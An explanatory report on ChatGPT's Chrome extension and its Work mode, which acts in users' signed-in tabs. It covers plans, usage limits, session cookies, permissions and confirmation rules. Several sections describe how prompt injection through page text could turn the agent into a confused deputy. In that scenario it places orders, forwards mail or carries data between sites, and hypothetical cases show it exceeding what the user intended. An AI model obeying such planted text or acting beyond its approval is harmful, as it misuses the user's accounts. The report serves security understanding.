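# Security and consent when ChatGPT's Work mode acts in a user's own Chrome tabs

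## What OpenAI released in October 2026 and which plans have it

On 15 October 2026, OpenAI updated the extension that connects ChatGPT to Chrome. ChatGPT can now read the pages a user has open and, in one of its two modes, click and type in them. It does this in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to an email account, a bank or an employer's systems.

A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser. Chrome lists an extension's permissions when a user installs it, and an extension with broad permissions can read and change what appears on any website.

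A signed-in session begins when someone logs in to a website. The site sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. While the session lasts, the site treats the browser's requests as coming from the user and usually does not ask for the password again.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions. In a browser, it looks at a page, chooses a step such as pressing a button, checks the result and continues until the task seems complete. An agent inside someone's signed-in sessions can do much of what that person can do on those sites, which makes the extension useful but also raises security questions. The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an AI model treats text placed in a page, email or file as an instruction, although the user did not give it.

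### The announcement of 15 October

OpenAI announced the update in a thread on X. Rijo (2026) quoted the thread post by post in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI said it was bringing "the power of computer use to anyone who uses Chrome". Computer use is the industry's name for an AI model operating ordinary software by clicking and typing, as a person does.

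According to the thread, ChatGPT can now gather information from across the open tabs in Chat mode and control the tabs in Work mode. OpenAI's examples of control were sending messages, filling out forms and downloading files. ChatGPT can also sort a crowded window into tab groups. A second post introduced a redesigned side panel, which puts the user's whole ChatGPT history and both modes next to the page. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), a guide for IT staff, adds that the panel stays with the tab where the user opened it, and that the user can highlight text on the page to bring it into the conversation.

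*ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs* (Schoon, 2026), published by 9to5Google, also reproduces seven example prompts that OpenAI supplied. In one, the user asks ChatGPT to compare three couches open in different tabs. In another, the user asks it to fill out a registration form from an event brief "and stop before submitting". In a third, the user asks it to fill out a form for a new dentist and add the appointment to their work and personal calendars. None of the seven is explicitly a request to submit a form or send a message, although OpenAI put sending messages first in its list of what Work can do. The closest is a request to compare contractors and draft an email to the best one.

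Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* that ChatGPT can fill in such forms with details from the user's ChatGPT history and from connected plugins, which link to outside services such as Gmail or Slack. ChatGPT could therefore fill in a dentist's form with things the user told it months earlier for some other purpose.

The Chrome Web Store showed 7,000,000 users for the extension on 19 October, according to Digital Matters. Most of them had presumably installed it before the update. The figure doesn't measure how many have ever let ChatGPT control a tab.

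### From Atlas and Codex to the present extension

Before October, ChatGPT could already act in a user's signed-in browser, but the user had to switch to Atlas, OpenAI's own browser. Atlas had a ChatGPT sidebar and an agent mode, and according to OpenAI's help pages, the agent could use sites where the user had logged in.

The Chrome extension began as a tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Codex for Chrome* (2026), a blog post of 7 May, describes the kind of job its first users had in mind. Codex opens PagerDuty, a service that alerts engineers to outages, reads the open incidents through the user's login, and checks each against a second signed-in dashboard. By June the intended uses were broader. OpenAI's documentation at the time, *Codex Chrome extension*, named LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail as sites where the extension would help, and warned users to treat web page content as untrusted.

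ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presented it as an agent that can stay with a project for hours, act across a user's apps and files, and run tasks on a schedule. It used technology from Codex, which by then had more than 5 million weekly users, over a million of whom used it for work outside software development. On the same day, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, put ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar, and announced the end of Atlas.

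It gave no closing date for Atlas. By 16 October the browser had been retired and was no longer receiving updates, according to *OpenAI升级ChatGPT浏览器扩展* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI therefore retired it during the preceding fourteen weeks. Former Atlas users' open tabs, bookmarks and history do not transfer automatically when they switch to Chrome.

On 30 July the extension gained what OpenAI called side chat. The company's post, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* and TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* reprinted, invited users to ask about a YouTube video, refer to their open tabs or highlight text on a page. The post described only reading, but by August at the latest the chat could also act on pages. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* said that month that it could change filters on a dashboard, open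 a report or fill out a form. By mid-October the extension also worked in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, though without the side panel in Opera.

The October update added fewer new capabilities than the headlines suggested. OpenAI mostly took a feature that had developed among programmers and offered it to the general public, with a simpler division into two modes and a better panel.

### Which plans can control tabs

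ChatGPT has a Free version, three subscriptions for individuals (Go, Plus and Pro) and three plans for organisations (Business, Enterprise and Edu). OpenAI ended its October thread with "Available for all ChatGPT plans." Rijo pointed out that this could mean either that every plan gets tab control, or that every plan gets the extension but only some get tab control.

OpenAI did not clear this up in its *ChatGPT release notes*. As of 30 October, the entries for the 15th cover new voices, a programme for academic laboratories and a limit on user-made websites, and none mentions the extension.

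People on the Free plan have Work mode, but only in the desktop app. OpenAI included Work in that app on every plan at the July launch, and its product page, *ChatGPT Work*, still offered it to "all plans on macOS and Windows desktop" in November. For the web and phones, the page listed only Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu. Two independent guides agree about the Free plan. Engadget's *ChatGPT*, an August guide to the free tier, describes Work there as limited and available only through the desktop app, and TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* also says Free users reach it from the desktop. OpenAI left Go, a paid plan, off the web and mobile list, so Go subscribers also have Work only in the desktop app.

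The desktop list is the relevant one for tab control, because Work reaches the user's Chrome tabs through the desktop app. On the web and on phones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Work runs on OpenAI's computers and can use a cloud browser separate from the user's own. In OpenAI's August set-up instructions for Chrome, the user opens the desktop app, chooses Work, installs the Chrome plugin from the list of plugins and then adds the extension. The June documentation for the Codex version also shows a dependence on software outside the browser, since it lists a missing "native host", a program on the computer with which the extension communicates, among the causes of a failed connection. In October, according to 杨, the new functions still depended on the version of the desktop app.

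Free and Go users can therefore probably let ChatGPT control their Chrome tabs if they install the desktop app and start from there. This is an inference, and OpenAI's late-October help page is less definite than its product page. It lists Work in the desktop app "when included for your plan and workspace". The October thread also advertised Work inside the side panel, but a Free user who has the extension without the desktop app may find only Chat there. OpenAI could settle the question by stating in its extension documentation which plans have tab control and whether the side panel alone is enough.

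| Plan | Work in the desktop app | Work on web and mobile | Use of Work before the December change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | No | Limited |
| Go | Yes | No | No separate figure published |
| Plus | Yes | Yes | Weekly quota, released in five-hour windows |
| Pro | Yes | Yes | Larger allowance, raised for many subscribers on 29 October |
| Business | Yes | Yes | Depends on the seat; Premium seats have no five-hour limit |
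| Enterprise and Edu | Yes, if the organisation permits it | Yes, if the organisation permits it | Administrators can set spending limits |

An organisation that pays for a plan that includes Work may still switch Work off for some or all of its members, so an employee cannot tell from the plan's name alone whether the extension will act in a tab.

### Usage limits and regions

Browser tasks start in a Work or Codex chat, and OpenAI applies the same usage structure to both. The allowance is not a fixed number of tasks, and a long job on a demanding model uses more of it than a short one. Plus subscribers therefore can't know in advance how many forms ChatGPT can fill in for them each month.

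OpenAI changed the usage limits several times in the second half of 2026. Android Authority reported that Plus subscribers got five-hour windows back on 25 August. The weekly quota remained, but users who exhausted one window had to wait for the next. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex and ChatGPT, explained that casual users had been accidentally using up their weekly quota and were then confused. On 29 October OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance for subscribers to the $100 and $500 Pro plans, and for those on the $200 plan who had been on a reduced allowance.

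The model that operates the browser can also differ between plans. OpenAI first released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for Work and Codex whose listed abilities include computer use, to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu. Plus subscribers have limited use of GPT-6 Astra in Work, while the more expensive Pro plans can use their full allowance on it. Two people with the same extension may therefore have different models operating their tabs, and test results for one model may not apply to another.

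OpenAI announced no regional exclusions for the Chrome extension, but some functions may still be unavailable in some regions, particularly as the company released them gradually. The only line on eligibility in the October thread concerned plans, and in July OpenAI described the desktop app as available globally. The company has held back related features in Europe. Record & Replay, which works from recordings of a user's workflow and requires computer use, was at first unavailable in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's June notes for Business customers. In September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computers, but excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

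### The change under way in December

In late November OpenAI told paying customers that it would soon reduce the separation between Chat and Work. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have one allowance for both ChatGPT and Codex from December, measured in tokens, the small units of text and other data that a model processes. Instant chat, the quickest kind of answer, would not count toward it. Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI did not disclose the size of the new allowance.

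Some customers got the new system early. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported a test among selected Pro subscribers, and TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quoted a Plus user's complaint in its title. In early December, OpenAI's Business pricing page still described the shared limit as "starting in December", so the change had begun but may not have reached everyone. The notice did not mention Free or Go, so it adds nothing to what was known in October about tab control on those plans.

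OpenAI wrote that it was merging the allowances because it was bringing the "agentic capabilities of Work into the main ChatGPT experience". For paying users, that reason matters more than the quota. In October, Chat read tabs and Work acted in them, so users could tell from the mode what to expect. If the ability to act moves into the main conversation, the mode will no longer show them which to expect, and they will have to rely more on the permission questions ChatGPT asks along the way.

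## Reading a tab and acting in it under the user's login

The division between Chat and Work depends on the difference between reading a web page and acting in it. Rijo describes reading as retrieval, in which ChatGPT takes text from pages that Chrome has already loaded and uses it to answer a question. ChatGPT acts when it gives the browser an input of its own, such as a click, a keystroke, an address to open or a file to save. This definition is easy to apply because it is based only on inputs, but some inputs are trivial, and ChatGPT can do damage just by answering a question.

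Suppose a bakery owner wants help deciding whether to renew her contract with a flour supplier. She has three tabs open in Chrome. She is logged in to her email in one and to the supplier's site in another, where she can see her prices and invoices, change the delivery address and order on credit. The third is a public page where anyone can review the supplier.

| Open tab | What Chat could do | What Work could do as well |
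|---|---|---|
| Email | Summarise the message she has open; suggest a reply for her to copy | Search the mailbox and open other messages; write, send, forward or delete messages |
| Supplier's account page | Compare the prices and invoices on the page with the supplier's email | Download invoices, change the delivery address, place an order |
| Public review page | Summarise the reviews | Open more reviews and follow links; post a review, if the site lets her |

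The table lists what the access makes possible, but Work normally needs her approval to use each site, and OpenAI says ChatGPT asks again before steps such as sending a message or making a purchase.

Acting in a tab also lets ChatGPT read more. A webmail tab usually holds a list of recent messages and whichever one is open, so Chat can read only those. Work can type the supplier's name into the search box and read years of correspondence.

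### Drafts, unsubmitted forms and links that do something

Gmail saves drafts as they are typed, so a reply that Work writes there and leaves unsent is already stored on Google's servers, although nobody has received it and the baker can delete it. If Chat writes the same reply in the side panel, her mailbox doesn't change until she pastes the text in. OpenAI's example prompt about drafting an email to a contractor could lead to either result. The difference matters more in a shared Google Doc, where colleagues can watch the words appear.

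A web page can run scripts that collect what is typed into a form before it is submitted, even if ChatGPT is told to "stop before submitting", as in OpenAI's own example. In *Leaky Forms*, Senol and colleagues (2022) had a crawler fill in email fields on the 100,000 most popular websites without submitting the forms. Addresses went to tracking, marketing or analytics companies on 1,844 sites when the crawler visited from the EU and on 2,950 when it visited from the United States. The study predates the extension and concerns ordinary websites, but such a script works the same way whether a person or ChatGPT fills in the form.

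OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that site tools follow the same confirmation rules as other browser tasks, so ChatGPT asks immediately before it sends sensitive information. If a page collects text as it is entered, ChatGPT should ask before entering it, because the page will already have the information by the time ChatGPT is ready to click the submit button.

On many sites, opening a link can change something, although the HTTP standard, which governs requests between browsers and websites, treats it as a safe action that should only fetch a page. Opening a link can unsubscribe someone from a mailing list or confirm an email address, and opening a LinkedIn profile can notify its owner. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster. Some web applications used ordinary links for deletion,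 so the program deleted people's work by following them.

Opening a link is an input, so it falls under Work mode. The baker's supplier might email her a link that renews her contract as soon as it opens. If she asks Work mode to look into the renewal, she has approved some clicking but has hardly agreed to renew.

Reading can also do harm even when ChatGPT doesn't click or type anything. Suppose Chat tells the baker that she must give thirty days' notice to leave the contract when the page says ninety. She waits, misses the date and pays for another year. ChatGPT clicked nothing, so it had no reason to ask for confirmation, and the supplier's records show only that a customer failed to cancel. Unlike in Work, she had a chance to catch the error before it cost her anything. But she may not have checked the summary against the page, since people ask for summaries largely to avoid reading the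 original.

### What enters the conversation and what OpenAI keeps

ChatGPT can view the open tabs when the user tags Chrome in its web or desktop app, as Owen explained in *What ChatGPT reading your Chrome tabs means for you* (2026), relaying a report by The Verge. Owen advises treating the tabs as part of the chat once Chrome is tagged, and closing sensitive ones before tagging it.

According to OpenAI's June documentation for the Codex version of the extension, the company does not keep a separate, complete record of the user's Chrome actions. It stores browser activity that becomes part of the context, the material the model works from during a conversation. The documentation lists page text, screenshots, summaries and tool calls, which are the model's requests to the software that operates the browser. The documentation predates the October update, so details may have changed.

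A screenshot taken to find one message in an inbox also shows who else has written and about what. The baker's supplier prices stay in the conversation after she closes the tab, along with a customer's complaint that happened to be on the screen.

Browsing history can enter the conversation too. The June documentation warns that this history may include search terms, the addresses of internal company pages and activity from other devices where the person uses Chrome. A question asked on a work laptop could bring in searches from a phone at home. ChatGPT must ask permission each time before it uses the history, and the user cannot make that permission permanent.

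The permissions Chrome requests at installation are broader than any of this. Besides access to every website, they can include managing downloads and using the page debugger, a developer tool that can inspect a page and simulate mouse and keyboard input. Chrome grants these permissions to the extension as a whole. OpenAI's settings and confirmations then determine how much of that access ChatGPT uses in a particular task, so the user relies on OpenAI's software to stay within limits narrower than Chrome's.

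Once page content is in a conversation, OpenAI's ordinary data settings apply to it. On personal plans, OpenAI may use conversations, including images and files, to improve its models, depending on the user's choice under Data controls. By default, it does not train on content from Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces, according to its December help page on consumer data. The bakery owner's choice of plan therefore affects whether OpenAI may use her supplier's prices to improve its models, and the supplier has no say in it.

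Even if a user opts out of training, a limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors may still look at conversations to investigate abuse, give support or deal with legal matters. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the content from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. In October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN. OpenAI says that locking a chat does not change the retention or training settings.

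Temporary chats stay out of the history and create no memories, and OpenAI does not use them for training, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A chat stops being temporary if the user saves it.

ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts from one conversation to another, can also bring private information into a web page. According to the June documentation, Codex may use relevant saved memories while it works in Chrome if Memories is on. The documentation does not specify whether a page read in Chrome can create new memories. Since Gangwar reports that ChatGPT can also draw on the user's chat history when it fills in forms, it could plausibly enter something it read in the baker's email one week into a form the next.

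### Why a signed-in tab gives the agent so much power

Because a site relies on the session cookie after login, the agent can use a session without ever knowing the password. If the baker asks Work to reorder flour, the order goes through like this:

1. On Monday she logs in to the supplier's site with her password and a code from her phone. The supplier's server starts a session and sends Chrome a cookie.
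2. On Wednesday she asks Work to repeat last month's order. ChatGPT reads the account page, finds the order button and clicks it through the extension.
3. The page prepares the same request that it would prepare if she had clicked. Chrome attaches the cookie.
4. The supplier's server finds a valid session, matches it to her account and accepts the order.
5. The supplier's records show an order from her account, sent from her usual browser and internet connection.

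The server receives no information identifying who clicked. The speed or pattern of the clicks may suggest that software is at work, but the cookie can't confirm it. The code from her phone can't either, because she entered it on Monday. Some sites require the password again or a new code before a bank transfer or a change of address, which stops an agent that has only the session.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's own computers, adds a cryptographic signature to each request and names chatgpt.com as the source. A website can identify the browser by checking the signature against a public key, then admit or refuse it. OpenAI describes this only for the cloud browser. When ChatGPT works in the baker's own Chrome, her supplier has no comparable signature to check.

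### How information crosses from one site to another

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which generally stops a script on one site from reading a page from another. An origin is the combination of protocol (such as https), host and port (the number that identifies a service on a computer). Without the policy, a script on the review page could request the baker's inbox, Chrome would attach her email cookie to the request, and the script could read the response.

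The policy restricts scripts inside pages, but not the user, who may copy a paragraph from an email and paste it into a review. ChatGPT can likewise read the email tab, keep what it read in its context and type some of it on the review page. Chrome detects no violation because the review page received keystrokes and requested no data from the email site.

Site approvals alone do not close this gap. The baker may have good reasons to approve both her email site and the review site, yet never want anything to pass from one to the other. According to OpenAI's guide to site tools, before sharing sensitive information ChatGPT explains what it will send, where and why, and asks for confirmation even if the user has already approved the site. This rule is useful, but it is weaker in one respect than the same-origin policy, which Chrome applies mechanically to every script. The confirmation rule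 works only if ChatGPT recognises that a piece of information is sensitive and that typing it would amount to sharing it.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, named the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper recounts an episode, with some details altered, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

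Hardy's deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led by someone else to misuse it. The compiler had one permission from Tymshare and took its instructions from the user, but it could not check whether the permission was meant for those instructions. ChatGPT is in a similar position in the baker's Chrome. It has her authority at the supplier's site, and its context mixes her request with text that strangers wrote on the review page. If it mistakes a review for an instruction, whoever wrote the review can use her account without her password.

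Cross-site request forgery makes the browser a confused deputy. A hostile page causes the browser to send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookie for that site. Sites defend against this by putting a secret value that the hostile page cannot read in their own forms. This defence does little against a misled agent, because ChatGPT would fill in the real form on the site's own page and submit the secret value with it.

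Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which followed its rules without judgement, ChatGPT may notice that an instruction to change a delivery address does not belong in a flour review, and ignore it. But a capable model does not remove the flaw Hardy described, that the program had more authority than the job required. His remedy was to hand over authority together with the task. A user would give the compiler access to one output file, and the compiler could use that access for nothing else. An equivalent for the baker would be to give ChatGPT access to her invoices without the power to place orders or change her address.

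### Four ways of giving ChatGPT access

OpenAI offers several routes to the same websites, and they differ in how close they come to Hardy's remedy.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own Chrome | Open tabs, existing signed-in sessions and, if the user agrees each time, browsing history | Site approvals, action confirmations, and any second login the site demands |
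| Built-in browser in the desktop app | Sites the user opens there, and accounts she signs in to there | Separate cookies and history, plus the same kinds of permission questions |
| Cloud browser | Sites that admit it, and accounts the user signs in to there | Separate cookies, permission questions, and signatures that let sites refuse it |
| Connected app with restricted permissions | The data and operations that the service offers and the user or administrator has granted | The service rejects anything outside the grant |

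The first arrangement starts with the most access. The baker may have stayed logged in to forty sites over the years, and once she approves one, ChatGPT can use her existing session there. These sessions also make the arrangement convenient, because she has nothing to set up for each site.

According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser has its own browser state and does not use her Chrome profile, so it starts with none of her Chrome sessions. She has to log in again for each site, which lets her decide which accounts ChatGPT can reach. The separation weakens as she adds accounts, because the built-in browser also supports password management and autofill. If she logs in to her email and her supplier's site there, ChatGPT can carry information between the two just as it can in Chrome.

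Some websites also offer ChatGPT site tools in this browser, though not in Chrome. These are functions that a site provides directly to AI agents, so that ChatGPT can, for example, update a shopping cart without searching for the right button. OpenAI acknowledges that site tools may expose functions that the visible page lacks. It adds a review of each call before ChatGPT makes it and lets the user switch site tools off.

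The cloud browser separates the agent further from the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it cannot use the tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies or extensions in the user's personal browser. At launch it could not sign in to websites, but on 25 August OpenAI announced that it could sign in to some. The user enters the password, by hand or with a password manager, in a form that sends it directly to the remote browser without exposing it to the model. Before the form appears, a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to steal a password with a fake page.

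MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found the system awkward the day after its release. The reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac, and some websites' security measures blocked the login. It worked better on an iPhone, where the reviewer logged in to two sites and could then use them through ChatGPT on the Mac as well. The cloud sessions evidently followed the ChatGPT account across devices, so anyone who gets into that account may also be able to use them.

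The cloud browser keeps working after the user shuts her computer, though it pauses when it needs a login or a confirmation. She therefore can't supervise it as closely as when ChatGPT works in a tab in front of her. But an error or attack in the cloud browser cannot reach a site she has never logged in to there, even if that site is open in her own Chrome.

A connected app comes closest to Hardy's remedy. It usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a service give another program a token for particular permissions, called scopes. If the token covers only reading, the service rejects any attempt by the model to write, regardless of whether the model has misunderstood the user or been tricked.

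According to *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026), OpenAI's release notes for large organisations, administrators have been able since June to choose whether ChatGPT can join a Slack channel, create a reminder or upload a file. Some of these actions require extra Slack scopes. These action-by-action choices don't apply when the agent works in a Chrome tab where a person is logged in to Slack. There, it can use any button Slack shows that person, within the limits OpenAI sets.

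Scopes can still be too broad for the task. Permission to read email typically covers every message, not just those about flour, and a program with permission to write can write the wrong thing. Many small suppliers will have no connected app, so the baker has to use a browser. Where an app exists and supports the task, OpenAI recommends it over the cloud browser.

### Dots and saved logins

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, use their own cloud browser. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to supported websites with a login the user has saved, once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which cites OpenAI's release notes and help pages. The login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or a phone's password manager. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) also reports the first two options.

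Many more users gained access to dots at the same time as this change. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and ended the earlier exclusion of the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves, and OpenAI says the model does not see the password. But the supplier's server accepts orders from anyone with a valid session. After the baker approves the login once, her dot stays signed in until the session expires, which takes weeks on some sites. It may use the session when she isn't looking at a screen.

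OpenAI says the user must take over the browser for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, and that a dot should ask before making a payment or a booking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. These limits may make a dot safer than Work in Chrome for a single dangerous step. They do less to protect the information a dot reads, and a supplier's account page or a mailbox contains much that someone could misuse without moving any money.

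A dot still cannot see the baker's open Chrome tabs through its cloud browser. But a password manager may hold the logins for most of her accounts, and the dot can use any login she approves on a website OpenAI supports. OpenAI has not published a list of those websites. She can sign the dot out of a site by clearing that site's cookies in the cloud browser settings. She has to remove the saved login separately, and Xcelcor found no help page on how to do that in ChatGPT's password manager.

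## The permission settings and what each one allows

Chrome shows its own permission prompt when a user installs the extension. ChatGPT prompts the user later, when a task requires access to a website or the browsing history, or involves a step with consequences. OpenAI described most of these settings in June 2026, when the extension was still for Codex, and had reworded some of them by October.

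### Chrome's permissions at installation

Chrome may ask the user to accept eight permissions, according to OpenAI's June documentation. They cover access to all websites, downloads, the page debugger, bookmarks, notifications, tab groups, communication with programs outside the browser, and browsing history.

The permission to "Read and change all your data on all websites" includes pages behind a login. The debugger permission gives the extension access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which lets it click, type, run its own code inside a page and inspect the requests the page sends. Chrome normally shows a bar at the top of the window while an extension uses the debugger, and the user can cancel the connection there.

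Chrome grants the list as a whole, so the user can't allow tab groups but refuse the debugger. The permissions last until she switches the extension off or removes it, and Chrome asks again only if a later version needs more.

Chrome lets users limit an extension's site access to chosen websites, or to when they click its icon. This limit applies to the extension's permission to read and change site data. The debugger is a separate permission, so the limit alone may not keep ChatGPT out of a tab.

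To let ChatGPT upload a file from their computer, the user also has to open the extension's details in Chrome and turn on "Allow access to file URLs". This setting isn't limited to one file or folder, so a cautious user would turn it off after the upload.

### Approving a website

By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses a website for the first time, with a separate request for each host. In June, users could allow the host for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Digital Matters reported that by October they could allow once, allow a site, or allow all sites. In November, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a help page for administrators, used a third set of terms. Terms in the same row of the table below probably describe the same choice, but OpenAI has not published a list of equivalents.

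| What the user grants | June, Codex extension | October, ChatGPT extension | November, Enterprise help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary use of one site | Allow for the current chat | Allow once | Approval for one turn or one thread |
| Lasting use of one site | Always allow the host | Allow a site | Saved "Always allow" approval |
| Use of every site | Always allow browser content | Allow all sites | Saved approvals across all websites |

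A turn is the work ChatGPT does in response to one message, and a thread is the whole conversation. The bakery owner might ask ChatGPT to find an email and then, in a second message, to answer it. If her approval lasts one turn, ChatGPT has to ask again before it goes back to her mailbox. If it lasts for the thread, ChatGPT can return without asking, presumably even if she picks up the conversation a week later. Enterprise administrators can choose between the two, but it is unclear which one "allow once" means on a personal account.

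A host can also cover more or less than the user means to approve. Personal and work Gmail accounts logged in to the same Chrome profile share one host, so approving it for the personal mailbox also gives ChatGPT access to the work mailbox. Slack's web version likewise puts all of a person's workspaces on one host. But Google Docs has a different host from Gmail, so ChatGPT should ask again before it opens a document, even in the same Google account.

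If the user allows all sites, ChatGPT no longer asks for permission to use each one, including sites where the user opens an account later. OpenAI advises against the equivalent setting in the cloud browser. Users of that browser can instead review every request or choose "Auto approve", which lets ChatGPT check the address and ask them only if it seems unsafe.

### The lists of allowed and blocked sites

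ChatGPT keeps lasting approvals on a list. To withdraw one, the user opens the desktop app's settings, selects "Computer use", and then selects "Manage" next to Chrome, according to OpenAI's August walkthrough. The built-in browser and the cloud browser have their own settings pages, so if the baker no longer wants ChatGPT to use her supplier's site, she may have to check the settings for all three browsers.

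Under the June rules, if a user takes a site off the allowed list, ChatGPT asks again the next time. To block the site, the user has to put it on the blocked list. If she later removes it from there, ChatGPT can ask about it again.

The blocked list is useful because the user can fill it in before the first task, when no permission request is waiting for her answer. She could add her bank and payroll service the day she installs the extension. OpenAI's June documentation doesn't specify what happens if she has blocked a site but also allows all sites. In the cloud browser, a choice about one site overrides the general setting, and in administrators' rules a block takes precedence. The same order would make sense in Chrome, but she can check by blocking a harmless site and asking ChatGPT to open it.

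Withdrawing an approval affects only what ChatGPT does next. It doesn't take back a message that ChatGPT has sent or remove a page's text from an existing conversation.

### Browsing history

In June, each approval to use the browsing history covered only the request in hand, so the user had no standing permission to withdraw.

That may have changed. In November, OpenAI listed five capabilities for which an Enterprise administrator can let members save an approval across all websites: history, site access, uploads, downloads and full CDP access. Either the June rule no longer holds, or it holds only outside managed workspaces. A personal user who sees an option to remember her answer about history should assume that ChatGPT won't ask again if she selects it.

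Even when ChatGPT asks, the user approves access before she sees which history entries it will read. Suppose the baker wants to find a flour mill whose site she visited last Tuesday. The search could also turn up a medical question from the same afternoon. OpenAI's June description gives no limit in days or entries, so she can't tell in advance how much of that afternoon's history will enter the conversation.

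### Which actions bring a second question

OpenAI offers no read-only version of a site approval. Suppose the baker asks Work to check whether her supplier has replied about the contract. ChatGPT asks to use her webmail host, and she allows the site. Her approval covers nearly everything she could do there herself. Beyond checking for the reply, that includes sending messages, forwarding a conversation to a stranger, and setting up a rule that copies all her future mail to another address.

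After ChatGPT sends a first message, an action confirmation is therefore the main thing that can stop it from sending a hundred. OpenAI describes the triggers differently by product. For websites that a user has approved in Work, it lists sending a message, making a purchase and sharing sensitive information. For the cloud browser, it says ChatGPT should ask before steps that are hard to undo or that commit the user to something, whether financially, legally or through an account. Its examples include payments and bookings.

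OpenAI promises less for Computer Use, which lets ChatGPT operate desktop applications. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, the agent "may" ask before "sensitive or disruptive actions". OpenAI says ChatGPT may also ask before saving a file downloaded in the built-in browser.

ChatGPT should stop before the first of the hundred emails, since sending a message is a named trigger. It is less clear what should happen after the baker agrees, because none of these rules specifies how many messages one confirmation can cover. If she had asked for a holiday notice to a hundred customers, one question showing the text and the recipients would be enough, and asking again for each email would be absurd. But if ChatGPT had misread her request and was about to email everyone in her address book, a single question would help only if it included the number of recipients.

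Other mailbox actions are harder to classify. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so ChatGPT might reasonably treat deletion as reversible and not ask first. A forwarding rule changes the account and should count as consequential, although setting one up looks like filling in any other form. Archiving a message is easy to undo, but if ChatGPT archives the supplier's reply before the baker has seen it, she may miss the deadline for giving notice.

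The user can't withdraw a confirmation once ChatGPT has acted on it. She may also never be asked to confirm, at least in an Enterprise workspace with auto-review on, where an automatic check can handle "eligible browser actions" in her place. OpenAI doesn't list the eligible actions, so she can't tell from the help page whether sending an email is one of them.

A connected app handles this case better. According to OpenAI's guide for administrators, an administrator can choose a setting for these apps called "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking but requires it to ask before making changes. That is close to what the baker meant when she asked about one email. In Chrome, she has to rely on the wording of her request. On the help page for ChatGPT agent, a separate product, OpenAI advises against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", and the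 same advice makes sense for Work. "Tell me whether the mill has replied, and don't send anything" is a better request, but it is still only an instruction, and the model still has access to the send button.

### The Elevated Risk label

OpenAI marks some settings "Elevated Risk", with an exclamation mark inside a shield. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means a feature introduces risks that the industry's safety and security measures don't yet fully address. The most common is prompt injection. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that the risk has fallen enough.

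In the June documentation, two of the extension's settings carried the label: "Always allow browser content", which turns off the site questions, and access to browsing history. OpenAI warned that malicious or misleading page content could make Codex more likely to copy the history somewhere the user didn't intend. If OpenAI kept its June labels, "allow all sites" should carry the label too.

OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") describes three modes for what the ChatGPT desktop app does on the computer itself, such as editing files and running commands. In the standard mode, ChatGPT asks the user before it goes beyond its workspace. With auto-review, an automatic check decides on those requests, and OpenAI cautions that it can make mistakes. With full access, ChatGPT can edit any file and run commands that use the network, without approval. OpenAI links the last two modes to an explanation of elevated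 risks. Site approvals in Chrome don't replace these settings. Once ChatGPT has downloaded an invoice from the supplier's site, the local mode determines what it may do with the file.

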